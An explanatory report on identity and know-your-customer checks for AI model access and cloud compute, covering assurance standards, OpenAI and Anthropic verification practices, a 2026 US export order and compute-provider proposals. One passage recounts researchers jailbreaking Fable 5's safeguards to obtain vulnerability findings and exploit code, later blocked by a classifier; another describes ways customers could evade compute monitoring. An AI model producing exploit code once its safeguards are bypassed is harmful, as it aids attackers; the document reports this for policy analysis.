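# National Digital Identity and Identity Checks for AI Models and Cloud Compute

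## What an identity check on AI access must establish

A company uses an identity check on AI access to find out who is using its AI model or renting computing power to build one. The checks under discussion mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and compute, the processing power (mostly from specialised chips in data centres) used to train and run them. They are modelled on the "know your customer" (KYC) laws in banking, which require banks to identify customers, assess the risk they pose and keep monitoring their accounts. Governments and AI companies increasingly want similar checks for AI.

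Many states now offer their residents a national digital identity, a state-issued or state-backed way to prove who they are electronically, such as an ID card with a chip or a phone wallet app, supported by registers and rules. *Lessons from National Digital ID Systems for Privacy, Security, and Trust* (Larkin and DiResta, 2025) examines seven of these systems, including Estonia's, India's and Nigeria's, and concludes that people adopt them largely because they need them for banking, benefits or health care. States did not design them for access to AI. Whether they help with it depends on what an AI company or data centre has to know about a customer, which varies more than the word "identity" suggests.

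### How people get access, and why anyone would check

Most people use a frontier model through a consumer app, which often requires only an email address and a password. Developers instead use a programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model over the internet and get text back. To get access, the software sends a key, a long string of characters that the AI company has issued to the account. A developer may build a product on the API and have thousands of users with whom the AI company never deals. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, sells access both ways, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) lists both the app and the developer platform.

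Large firms often buy through a cloud reseller, which then holds the customer's account, so the company that made the model cannot enforce a check alone. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, it asked Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, to cut off users in all regions, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

A customer who rents compute, by contrast, gets the use of machines and decides what to run on them, including the training of a new model. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, notes that some developers buy chips and build their own data centres, but that many rent from providers such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Renting compute this way is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

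The case for checking these customers' identities rests on four largely separate worries. The first is misuse. A model that can find security holes in a bank's software is useful to the firm the bank has hired to fix them, but BlueDot Impact argues that an AI company should not give the same access to an unknown entity in North Korea. The second is export control. The United States restricts shipments of advanced chips to China and some other countries, but a company there that cannot buy the chips may be able to rent them in a third country. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, gives this as the reason for a new rule.

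AI companies also worry about competitors copying a model by sending it a very large number of questions and training their own model on the answers. A competitor can spread this traffic over many accounts so that none stands out. The last worry is accountability, which means being able to trace who was responsible after something goes wrong. This matters outside AI too, and the proofing volume of the US *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who changes the rate at which a dam releases water.

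Knowing who a customer is does not reveal what they intend to do. BlueDot Impact's outline of customer checks for AI companies therefore combines an ID document with questions about intended use, a risk profile, monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs, and reports of suspicious activity to the police. National digital identity could help with the ID document and perhaps with some of the facts in the risk profile, but not with the rest.

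### Proofing, authentication and attributes

People use "verification" for at least three things. Identity proofing establishes, usually once, that an applicant is the real person they claim to be. Authentication confirms at each login that the user is the account holder who enrolled earlier. According to NIST's *Glossary*, the user proves "possession and control" of something tied to the account, such as a password or a security key. Attribute verification confirms a single fact about a person or company, such as nationality, age or place of registration. A company can be certain of a customer's name and still not know the one attribute it needs to apply a rule.

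Official standards grade the strength of a check in assurance levels. The US reference text is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body. Private companies can choose whether to adopt it. The guidelines have separate scales for proofing (IAL1 to IAL3), for authentication (AAL1 to AAL3) and for passing identity data between organisations. Because the scales are separate, an account can have a very strong login and no name behind it. NIST allows anonymous or pseudonymous accounts wherever a service does not need confidence in the user's real-life identity. The current edition also added controls against deepfakes and against injection attacks, in which a fraudster feeds false images straight into the checking software (NIST, 2025).

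The EU's counterpart is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS. It uses one scale (low, substantial, high) to rate a whole identity scheme, from enrolment to login. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1502* (2015) sets out the elements of each level, and a scheme must normally meet all of them to claim that level. A scheme with excellent enrolment but a weak login therefore does not qualify as high.

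| | US proofing | US authentication | EU eIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | IAL1: the provider checks name, date of birth and similar facts against reliable records, and takes some steps to tie them to the applicant | AAL1: one factor, such as a password | Low: the provider may assume that the evidence is genuine and belongs to the applicant; one factor at login |
| Middle | IAL2: more evidence, and stricter tests that the applicant is its rightful owner; can happen remotely | AAL2: two different factors, with a phishing-resistant option | Substantial: the provider checks the evidence and takes steps against stolen or expired documents; two factors |
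| Highest | IAL3: a trained agent deals with the applicant on site and collects at least one biometric | AAL3: two factors, including a cryptographic key that nobody can export from its hardware | High: typically a comparison of the applicant's face or another physical trait with an authoritative source; protection against highly capable attackers |

The levels in each row are not exactly equivalent. For example, IAL3 always involves an on-site session with an agent, while a scheme can reach the EU's "high" level by relying on an earlier check of equal strength.

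### Five questions

A check on AI access may have to answer up to five questions:

1. Is the evidence genuine, and does it belong to the applicant?
2. Is this a distinct person, and not somebody who already has an account under another name?
3. What is their nationality, or where do they live?
4. Which organisation do they act for, and who controls it?
5. Is the verified person still the one using the account?

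Identity standards are strongest on whether the evidence is genuine and belongs to the applicant. Temoshok and colleagues divide proofing into resolution (picking out one individual), validation (confirming that the evidence and the facts on it are authentic and accurate) and verification (confirming that the applicant is the person to whom the issuer gave the evidence). A stolen passport passes validation because it is genuine, but it should fail verification when software or an agent compares the applicant's face with the photo.

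Resolution deals with duplicates only among one provider's own users, which Temoshok and colleagues call the population served. A person banned by one AI company can therefore appear to be a new customer at another. To catch them, the companies would need either shared records or an identifier that stays the same across companies. A national register could in principle supply such an identifier.

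The US guidelines let an applicant complete identity proofing without anyone recording their citizenship. Temoshok and colleagues require a government identifier, such as a passport or driver's licence number, and recommend collecting name, date of birth and an address. A provider may ask for further attributes, such as nationality, after a privacy risk assessment. This gap became important in June 2026, when the US government barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The company, which according to GovConWire could not reliably verify nationality in real time, switched both off for everybody. Tracing users' internet connections would not have solved the problem, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

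The US proofing guidelines do not help with checking organisations because they apply only to human beings. The EU rules do cover companies. At level high, the European Commission requires the company's name, its legal form and a unique national identifier, which the provider checks against an authoritative source. At the two upper levels, the provider must also use information from an authoritative source to verify the link between a person and the company. At every level, that person may delegate their role to somebody else but remains accountable. The Commission does not require any information about owners. A check can therefore confirm that a company exists and that a particular person may act for it without identifying its beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls it.

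An identity check at sign-up does not show who is using the account a month later. A service can make users log in again. Under the authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a session should last no more than 30 days at AAL1 and 24 hours at AAL2, and must not exceed 12 hours at AAL3. Repeated logins protect account holders against thieves but do very little to stop them from lending or selling the login. NIST states that the levels "are not intended to protect against willful disclosure" and that few technical controls can detect it. Access through a programming interface is harder to tie to a person, because anyone who holds the key can use it and nobody logs in. NIST states that its guidelines do not explicitly address access to such interfaces on a person's behalf.

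### Two customers

Few policies require all five answers. For example, a freelance developer who is a Brazilian citizen living in Lisbon might pay for API access to a frontier model. If the AI company only wants to keep out people it has already banned, it has to know that she is not one of them under a new name. It can establish this without her name or nationality, so long as she cannot obtain a second identity. If the company reserves some hacking-related abilities for people who defend computer systems, it needs her real identity, proof of her profession (which is unlikely to be on an ID card) and reasonable confidence that she is not sharing her API key. Under an order like the one of June 2026, her citizenship would determine whether she could have access, regardless of her profession or legal residence in Portugal.

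Suppose a company in Singapore wants to rent several thousand advanced chips. The company is registered, and its Canadian director has valid identity papers. Under the US compute rule of November 2026, supplying such chips for a data centre can require a licence if the data centre provides more than a set amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other places (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain. If the Singapore company's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, the chip supplier may need a licence, whatever the director's nationality. For the same reason, a Chinese citizen renting the chips for a Swiss bank would not trigger the rule.

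These answers can be narrow. Suppose instead that a private individual in Shenzhen owns the Singapore company outright. The company then has no parent, so a supplier who looks only for parent companies will find no problem. Only a search for the beneficial owner would identify him. Even the best electronic ID for the director would not make that search easier.

### What "workable" means

A workable check must stop or slow the people the policy bars, admit the people entitled to access, keep the expense, time and loss of privacy tolerable, and work for foreign customers.

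The first test uses the word "slows" because any identity check can be evaded. NIST describes its own higher authentication levels as forcing attackers to have better capabilities and spend more resources. How much this helps depends on the threat. Someone who wants one dangerous answer from a model needs only a borrowed account for an afternoon, so delaying them by a week achieves little. Training a frontier model takes many chips for a long time, so a check that forces the customer to set up new companies every few months, or to split the work into small pieces, could seriously disrupt the project.

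An identity check must also admit people who are entitled to access, which is easy to forget because a company can always satisfy the first test by refusing everybody. Anthropic's shutdown in June kept out everyone the order covered, but it also kept out all the company's American customers. In practice, a check is more likely to wrongly refuse a smaller group, such as customers whose names have changed since their documents were issued or who don't have the right kind of document.

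An identity check costs money and loses customers who give up halfway, but its effect on privacy may matter more. BlueDot Impact points out that people use AI as a therapist or treat it almost as a friend, and that tying a verified identity to those conversations could harm them in many ways. It also doubts that such conversations need a model with very dangerous abilities. NIST says a service can separate its functions and let people use the less sensitive ones at a lower assurance level. An AI company could reduce the drawbacks of identity checks by leaving its ordinary models open to anyone with an email address and requiring strict identity proofing only for the few abilities that justify it.

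National identity systems are at a disadvantage in checking foreign customers, because each state built its own for its own residents. The EU has gone further than most in linking these systems, but the eIDAS duty to recognise another member state's electronic ID applies to public bodies' online services. The state that runs a scheme may set the terms on which private companies use it to check people. An American AI company would have to accept Estonia's terms to check a customer in Tallinn, then start again with another country's system for a customer in Lagos or São Paulo.

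## How AI companies check who uses their models

OpenAI and Anthropic ask some customers to photograph a physical identity document and sometimes to take a selfie. Both use the same contractor, Persona Identities, a US company that verifies identities for other businesses. Neither company's check uses national digital identity, so they have so far avoided connecting to each country's system separately.

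### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI began by screening names. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, it used Persona to compare new sign-ups with more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, a check that depends on customers giving their real names. In April 2025 the company announced a stricter check, Verified Organization, for developers who wanted to use certain future models through the API. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported that someone at the organisation had to present a government ID from a country the API supports, that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and that some organisations would not be eligible.

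OpenAI used to let a customer verify about four organisations a year with one passport. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* limits each individual to verifying one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify more may lose access. The limit is an attempt to establish that each verified customer is a different person, though only among OpenAI's own customers.

The ID must be an original, unexpired government document with a full name, a date of birth and a clear portrait. Passports, driving licences, national ID cards and residence permits qualify. Companies may also need business verification, which requires their legal name, address, registration or tax number, and an explanation of what they do or how they intend to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI may check the answers against official records and ask for proof that the applicant has authority to apply.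 It does not list the company's owners among the details it requests.

A customer who fails OpenAI's identity check keeps their existing access, but staff cannot override or explain the result. The customer can try again only if that particular check allows it. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer blamed a lockout on a language mismatch in the software that reads text from documents. Support replied that it could not reset the check, but that some advanced models might later become available without one.

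OpenAI checks people more strictly if they want to use its models for cybersecurity work. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity verification, and later added higher tiers for people willing to do more to prove that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak Access, and its tiers are named Blue and Red. Individual applicants go through a government ID check, further KYC checks and an assessment of "trust signals" such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that the company may also ask about the applicant's organisation and planned defensive work, and that approval is not automatic.

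A valid ID is therefore not enough. In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant complained that they were turned down after passing Persona's identity check. Support replied that the programme allowed no retries or appeals.

For individuals, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* also lists hardware security keys among the things to check for eligibility. A thief cannot copy such a key over the internet, but its owner can lend it to someone else. Members who don't meet the login requirement return to ordinary access. OpenAI has less control when a customer comes through another company. According to Botcrawl, a technology site, OpenAI may limit its more permissive cyber models on third-party platforms, where it has less information about users and their purposes.

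### Anthropic's check

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would ask some Claude users for identity documents. Its revised privacy policy, in force since 8 July, lets it verify age or identity "in certain circumstances" on the Free, Pro and Max plans, but the policy does not apply to business subscriptions, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026). The June 2026 version of Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* lists the triggers as access to certain capabilities, routine "platform integrity checks" and other safety and compliance measures. These triggers are so broad that a user asked for documents cannot tell whether they requested something sensitive or the company already suspected them.

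The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can look at them, for example when reviewing an appeal. By late August Anthropic had added a check for organisations, in which the person applying provides the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and their own photo ID.

Anthropic is more forgiving than OpenAI about failed identity checks. Users can try again in better light or with another document, and then write to the company. But Anthropic may ban an account after verification, which takes away far more than refusing an upgrade does. In June it listed four reasons for these bans: repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service, being under 18, and creating the account from an unsupported location. The August version omits age and location,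 though Anthropic does not present the shorter list as complete.

### Physical documents only

Anthropic refused digital and mobile IDs, such as driving licences stored on a phone, along with photocopies and screenshots, in both the June and August versions of the page. OpenAI also refuses mobile driving licences and digital ID cards. Neither company gives a reason. The rule also exists outside the AI industry. ID.me (2024), a US identity-verification company, listed digital driving licences as unacceptable documents.

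The reason is probably technical. These checks use a photograph, and a photograph of a digital ID shows only a picture on a screen, which a forger can copy easily. A digital signature makes the ID secure, but a company can check the signature only if the phone sends it the data directly and the company knows which issuers to trust. The company would have to build this connection for each digital ID scheme, whereas it can check passport photos from most countries in much the same way.

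National digital identity so far does little to help these two companies check their customers. Japan's My Number card has a chip that lets its holder prove their identity online. *OpenAI API Organization Authentication*, a guide from the Japanese company ax Inc., lists the card among the IDs that work for OpenAI's check, but the holder has to photograph the card and then their own face instead of using the chip. A driving licence would work just as well. An Estonian with an electronic ID has no advantage over someone from a country without electronic IDs, provided both have a valid photo card. National identity programmes may still help indirectly by giving photo cards to people who had none.

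### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government made a demand that none of these checks could meet. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work and made Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, generally available.

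Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*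 (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter as an "is informed" notice, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something. The provision that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. To reach foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule, which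 treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as sending it to their home country. The essay argues that using a chatbot probably doesn't fit this rule, because users see the model's answers but never its source code or its weights (the numbers that it learned in training). Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model through its answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak, since export law does not treat releasing a program's machine-readable form as a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

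A company filed a lawsuit along these lines on 23 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) called the order a significant new use of export powers. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the Bureau later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

On 26 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

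By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Its announcement did not mention users' nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it was unclear what, if anything, had changed to keep foreign nationals from gaining access.

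Several websites got this wrong. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that Fable 5 was back with mandatory identity checks and nationality-based blocking, then had to correct the story because both models were still offline on 22 June. The timing of Anthropic's new privacy policy encouraged such rumours, but Anthropic published it on 8 June, four days before the order. An Anthropic engineer also said the policy was unrelated to the two models, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*.

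### Excluding foreigners means checking citizens

The order named only foreigners, but most of the people who had to prove their nationality would have been American citizens. An unverified account could belong to a foreigner or an American, so a company that risks penalties for each foreigner it serves has to treat every unverified account as foreign. Americans then get access only by proving that they are American. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

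Simpler checks do not reliably establish citizenship. Users can lie when asked to declare it, and internet addresses show only location. Anthropic's existing ID check would not have been enough either, because it accepts driving licences. Gizmodo points out that licences in most US states do not show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them. A US passport would prove citizenship, but many Americans do not have one.

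Even checking everyone's passport would have produced mistakes. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the export rules do not count lawful residents of the United States as foreign nationals, so some holders of foreign passports were entitled to access. Anthropic would have needed to know each person's immigration status to identify them. But Tech Jacks Solutions told its readers that the ban included green-card holders, who are permanent residents. The Harvard reading is closer to the regulations, but a company with a few hours to comply could not have comfortably relied on it.

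Business customers add another difficulty. For example, the Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services plans to provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. Anthropic would have to check them one by one or trust their employer's records. The exemption of 26 June took the second approach by clearing whole organisations, including their foreign staff. Checking a hundred organisations is far easier than checking hundreds of millions of people, but it doesn't help anyone outside those organisations.

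How many people a company has to check depends on how many barred people the rule allows to get through and how much of the service it covers. The June order allowed none and covered every use of the two models. If a rule allows some, the company can check only accounts with warning signs, as Anthropic appears to do in its integrity checks. If a rule covers a single dangerous ability, the company can check only the people who want to use that ability, as OpenAI does in its cybersecurity programme. Both approaches spare most citizens an ID check, but neither would have satisfied Lutnick's letter.

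### Russian passports and the difference between nationality and location

According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), Anthropic refuses service to people who are physically in an unsupported region, such as Russia or China, and to companies registered there. It also refuses those companies' employees, wherever they live, and foreign companies controlled by owners in those regions. The page that sets out these rules did not change between May and November 2026, despite Russian reports of a new ban.

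These rules and the June order sort the same people differently:

| Person | June 2026 order | Anthropic's regional rules |
|---|---|---|
| Russian citizen living in New Zealand and working for a local firm | No access | Access |
| Brazilian tourist in Chicago | No access | Access |
| US citizen on a trip to Moscow | Probably no access, as the letter also covered exports by destination | No access while there |
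| Canadian in Toronto who works for a company registered in Moscow | No access | No access |

In practice the difference may be less clear. From 1 October 2026, users inside Russia reported that Anthropic was blocking their accounts, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). Blocking them fits the published rules, but later that month Russians living abroad also began to complain. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen in New Zealand on a four-year visa who used Claude for work. He lost his account two days after paying for his subscription, immediately after uploading his passport to verify his identity at Anthropic's request. Russians in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. One of them published a letter in which Anthropic's security team cited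 "a large number of signals" that violated its usage policy, without naming any.

Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its report, and Anthropic's regional policy does not mention citizenship. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone was responsible. The company has confirmed that it may ask for ID as part of routine checks and may ban accounts afterwards. In June, it confirmed that creating an account from an unsupported location was a possible reason for a ban.

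The timing suggests that the passport mattered. If the bans came within moments of the upload, something in the check probably triggered them. But Anthropic may have chosen these users for checks because it already suspected them, perhaps because they had signed up in Russia or logged in from there on a visit. Anyone working remotely for a Russian company would also be ineligible, wherever they live. The sample is skewed too, since people who pass a check rarely post about it. The experience of Chinese passport holders suggests that there is no blanket ban on nationalities. Some lost their accounts, but others passed, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) also reports.

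Perhaps the company is using the passport as a clue to location. Meduza reports that the bans affect people who live outside Russia but have no residence permit elsewhere. A residence permit, which is on OpenAI's list of accepted documents, would be better evidence of where somebody lives, because a passport shows only citizenship. A company that treats a passport as evidence of residence will wrongly exclude emigrants, including people who left because they opposed the government that issued their passport. It will also miss a Moscow resident who has a second passport from a supported country.

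OpenAI's customers face a similar uncertainty. In *Organization Verification Policy*, another thread on the company's forum, a developer asked whether a Russian ID made somebody ineligible wherever they lived. Someone replying complained that Persona gives very little information about which countries' documents it supports and why.

### Who should set the criteria

OpenAI and Anthropic chose most of these criteria themselves. A law could instead require identity checks for access to certain models, as banking law does for accounts, and could follow the duties that BlueDot Impact outlines for AI companies. The US government has mostly not taken this approach. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on testing advanced models is voluntary and avoids a licensing regime. Axios attributes this to David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, who feared "regulatory capture", meaning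 that the biggest AI companies would get rules that suit them.

There is a good case for leaving the choice to the companies. They see how people misuse their models and can change a check within days. OpenAI could replace its 90-day rule with a stricter one without waiting for a legislature. A statute might fix a list of models that soon goes out of date. A legal duty to verify customers would also burden small developers most, because they would pay for much the same systems with far less revenue.

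These checks give customers very little protection. The Russian in New Zealand could not find out which rule he had broken, and OpenAI's cybersecurity applicants could not appeal. A cautious company has little reason to care about a few thousand people it has wrongly refused, since they would bring in almost no revenue and a single scandal could do it serious harm. A customer refused by one company can also try a competitor with looser checks, so voluntary checks may protect the public less than they appear to.

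The government can also influence who gets access to a model even without a law. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a request from the administration, according to Axios. After the Fable order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A developer that follows this advice might build nationality checks that no legislature has voted for.

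Anthropic wants legislation that applies equally to all frontier developers. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic was writing about model safety, but the same argument applies to identity checks. A statute could specify which abilities require a check, which attribute matters and what counts as proof, including whether companies must accept digital IDs. It could also give people who fail a check the right to an explanation and an appeal.

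Legislators could still choose the wrong attribute to check. Commerce had legal force behind its letter, but it chose an attribute that Anthropic could not reliably verify and that had little to do with the threat. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models, both its own and other companies', could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found, so a foreigner denied access to Fable could have used one of those instead.

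## Customer checks for rented computing power

Until November 2026, US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American AI chips but not from renting the same chips in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). US cloud companies also did not have to verify their customers' identities. Closing this gap differs from checking chatbot users because the customer is usually a company.

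### Egan and Heim's scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how a regulator could run bank-style customer checks in AI, which Microsoft had already called for. The scheme would apply to companies that rent out enough advanced chips to train a frontier model, such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. Egan and Heim suggest it could also cover technology companies that train models on their own machines and so have no outside customer to check.

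The scheme would cover any customer, American or foreign, who used enough computation. Egan and Heim measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. They suggest an initial threshold equal to the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of the time. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so nearly all cloud customers would use far less. A provider can calculate each customer's total from its bills, because it charges by the hour and knows how fast each chip runs.

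A customer's total computation grows as they work, so nobody knows at the outset who will cross the threshold. Egan and Heim propose that providers set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reaches it without completing the check. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computation or far more. Customers who want thousands of chips normally have to negotiate with a sales team first.

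The check resembles the one a bank runs on its customers. The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors and board members. It would also identify every beneficial owner. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury definition, which covers anyone who has substantial control of the company or holds at least 25% of it. For each owner, the provider would record name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number, and check the answers against government registers at home and abroad. The customer would have to explain in general terms what the computing power was for. If the customer planned to sublet it, the provider would look into the subtenants too.

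Providers would record which customers they supplied or refused, but would report only those who matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim's possible warning signs include being on a US sanctions or export blacklist, having an unclear source of money, and requesting much more computing power than the best current models need. Another is having directors who are currently affiliated with a research institution in a "country of concern", though this sign alone would flag many ordinary academics.

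Egan and Heim consider controlling cloud access more precise than controlling chips. Once a chip has left for China, the United States cannot take it back or see how it is used, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. Export controls therefore have to block even small sales. A cloud provider knows how much each customer uses and can cut off access at any moment, so the government could act only on large users. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a July 2023 bill that would have banned all cloud access for users in China. They expected a ban to cost American companies business while China built its own chips or rented elsewhere. They favoured requiring a licence only when organisations on the Entity List, the US export blacklist, rent large amounts of compute.

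The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of renting. A provider can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run, but a customer who has finished the run can copy the model to other machines and keep it. The advantage that Egan and Heim describe therefore depends on the provider noticing a problem before the customer copies the model.

Egan and Heim also expect evasion. Banks in the United States have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones, which is called structuring. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several accounts or several cloud companies. Cloud companies could detect a project divided among them by comparing their customers, but US competition law may limit what rivals can share. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the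 names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. It would not help if the developer used a different shell company for each account.

Regulators would also need to revise the threshold regularly. Egan and Heim wrote that the computation used for training was doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow between 8-fold and 64-fold in three years, and a threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would soon cover many developers well behind the frontier. Regulators would have to weigh this growth against improvements in training efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

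### What a provider can see of the work

Cloud companies promise not to read their customers' code and data, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to do so. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude that a provider can probably still tell how much compute a job has used and what type of job it is, using information it mostly has already. The most important distinction is between large-scale training and inference, which means running a finished model.

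Billing records show how much computing power a customer uses. To identify the type of use, Egan and Heim point to how the chips are connected. Training a large model normally needs a big cluster with very fast links between the machines, and customers specify these links when they order. Egan and Heim also planned to study whether patterns in network traffic could distinguish training from inference.

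Without access to code and data, providers cannot currently verify finer details, such as which data a developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that customers will one day be able to prove such facts cryptographically while keeping everything else secret. They also list evasion as an unsolved problem. A developer who knows which patterns the provider looks for may be able to disguise a training run, though this might waste some of the compute.

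Unlike an identity check at sign-up, this kind of monitoring can reveal that a customer is not using the chips as it said it would. If a company says it will run a customer-service chatbot but its chip use then looks like training a new model, the provider has a reason to ask again who is using the account. Identity checks are still needed, because an accurate record of chip-hours is of little use to an investigator if the account is in a shell company's name.

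Many leading AI developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues therefore want the rules to cover internal use, so that a company cannot avoid them by claiming not to be a customer. A cloud company would then report on its own projects or those of its most valuable partner, which is a weaker safeguard than checking an unrelated customer.

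### The proposal of January 2024

The US government first tried to make customer checks compulsory because of hacking. Foreign hackers had been renting servers in the United States under false names and launching attacks from them, which made the hackers harder to trace. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) verify their foreign customers. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 added duties for foreign resellers and a duty to report foreign customers who train highly capable models. Both orders relied on a 1977 law that allows the president to restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency.

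Commerce published a proposed rule on 29 January 2024 that would have required every US provider to have a written customer identification programme. Providers would have had to determine whether each customer and beneficial owner was foreign, and verify the identity of those who were. The minimum information included name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. Providers could have chosen between documents and other methods of verification, so a national digital identity might well have qualified.

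A hacker could avoid the check by renting an American server through a small foreign reseller that did not check customers' identities. Commerce therefore proposed to make US providers responsible for their resellers. A provider could have sold through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification programme. The provider would have had to give Commerce a copy of that programme on request and drop resellers that did not comply. The proposal would also have let Commerce restrict accounts from a particular country or person with a record of malicious use.

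The separate duty to file AI reports would have applied when a foreign customer's purchases could lead to the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Biden's order provisionally set the threshold for such models at 10^26 operations, several times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The identity check had no threshold, so it would have covered someone renting one small server for a personal website.

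This breadth drew many of the cloud industry's objections. A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking its American customers too, much as Anthropic would have had to check American citizens to obey the June 2026 order. Cloud companies also warned that foreign customers would move to foreign competitors. Egan and Heim shared this concern about the United States acting alone, and wanted the country to persuade its allies to adopt the same checks. The most common reply to objections about cost is that business customers already have this information because their banks require it. That is convincing for a firm that rents a thousand chips, but much less so for a student who pays a few dollars a month.

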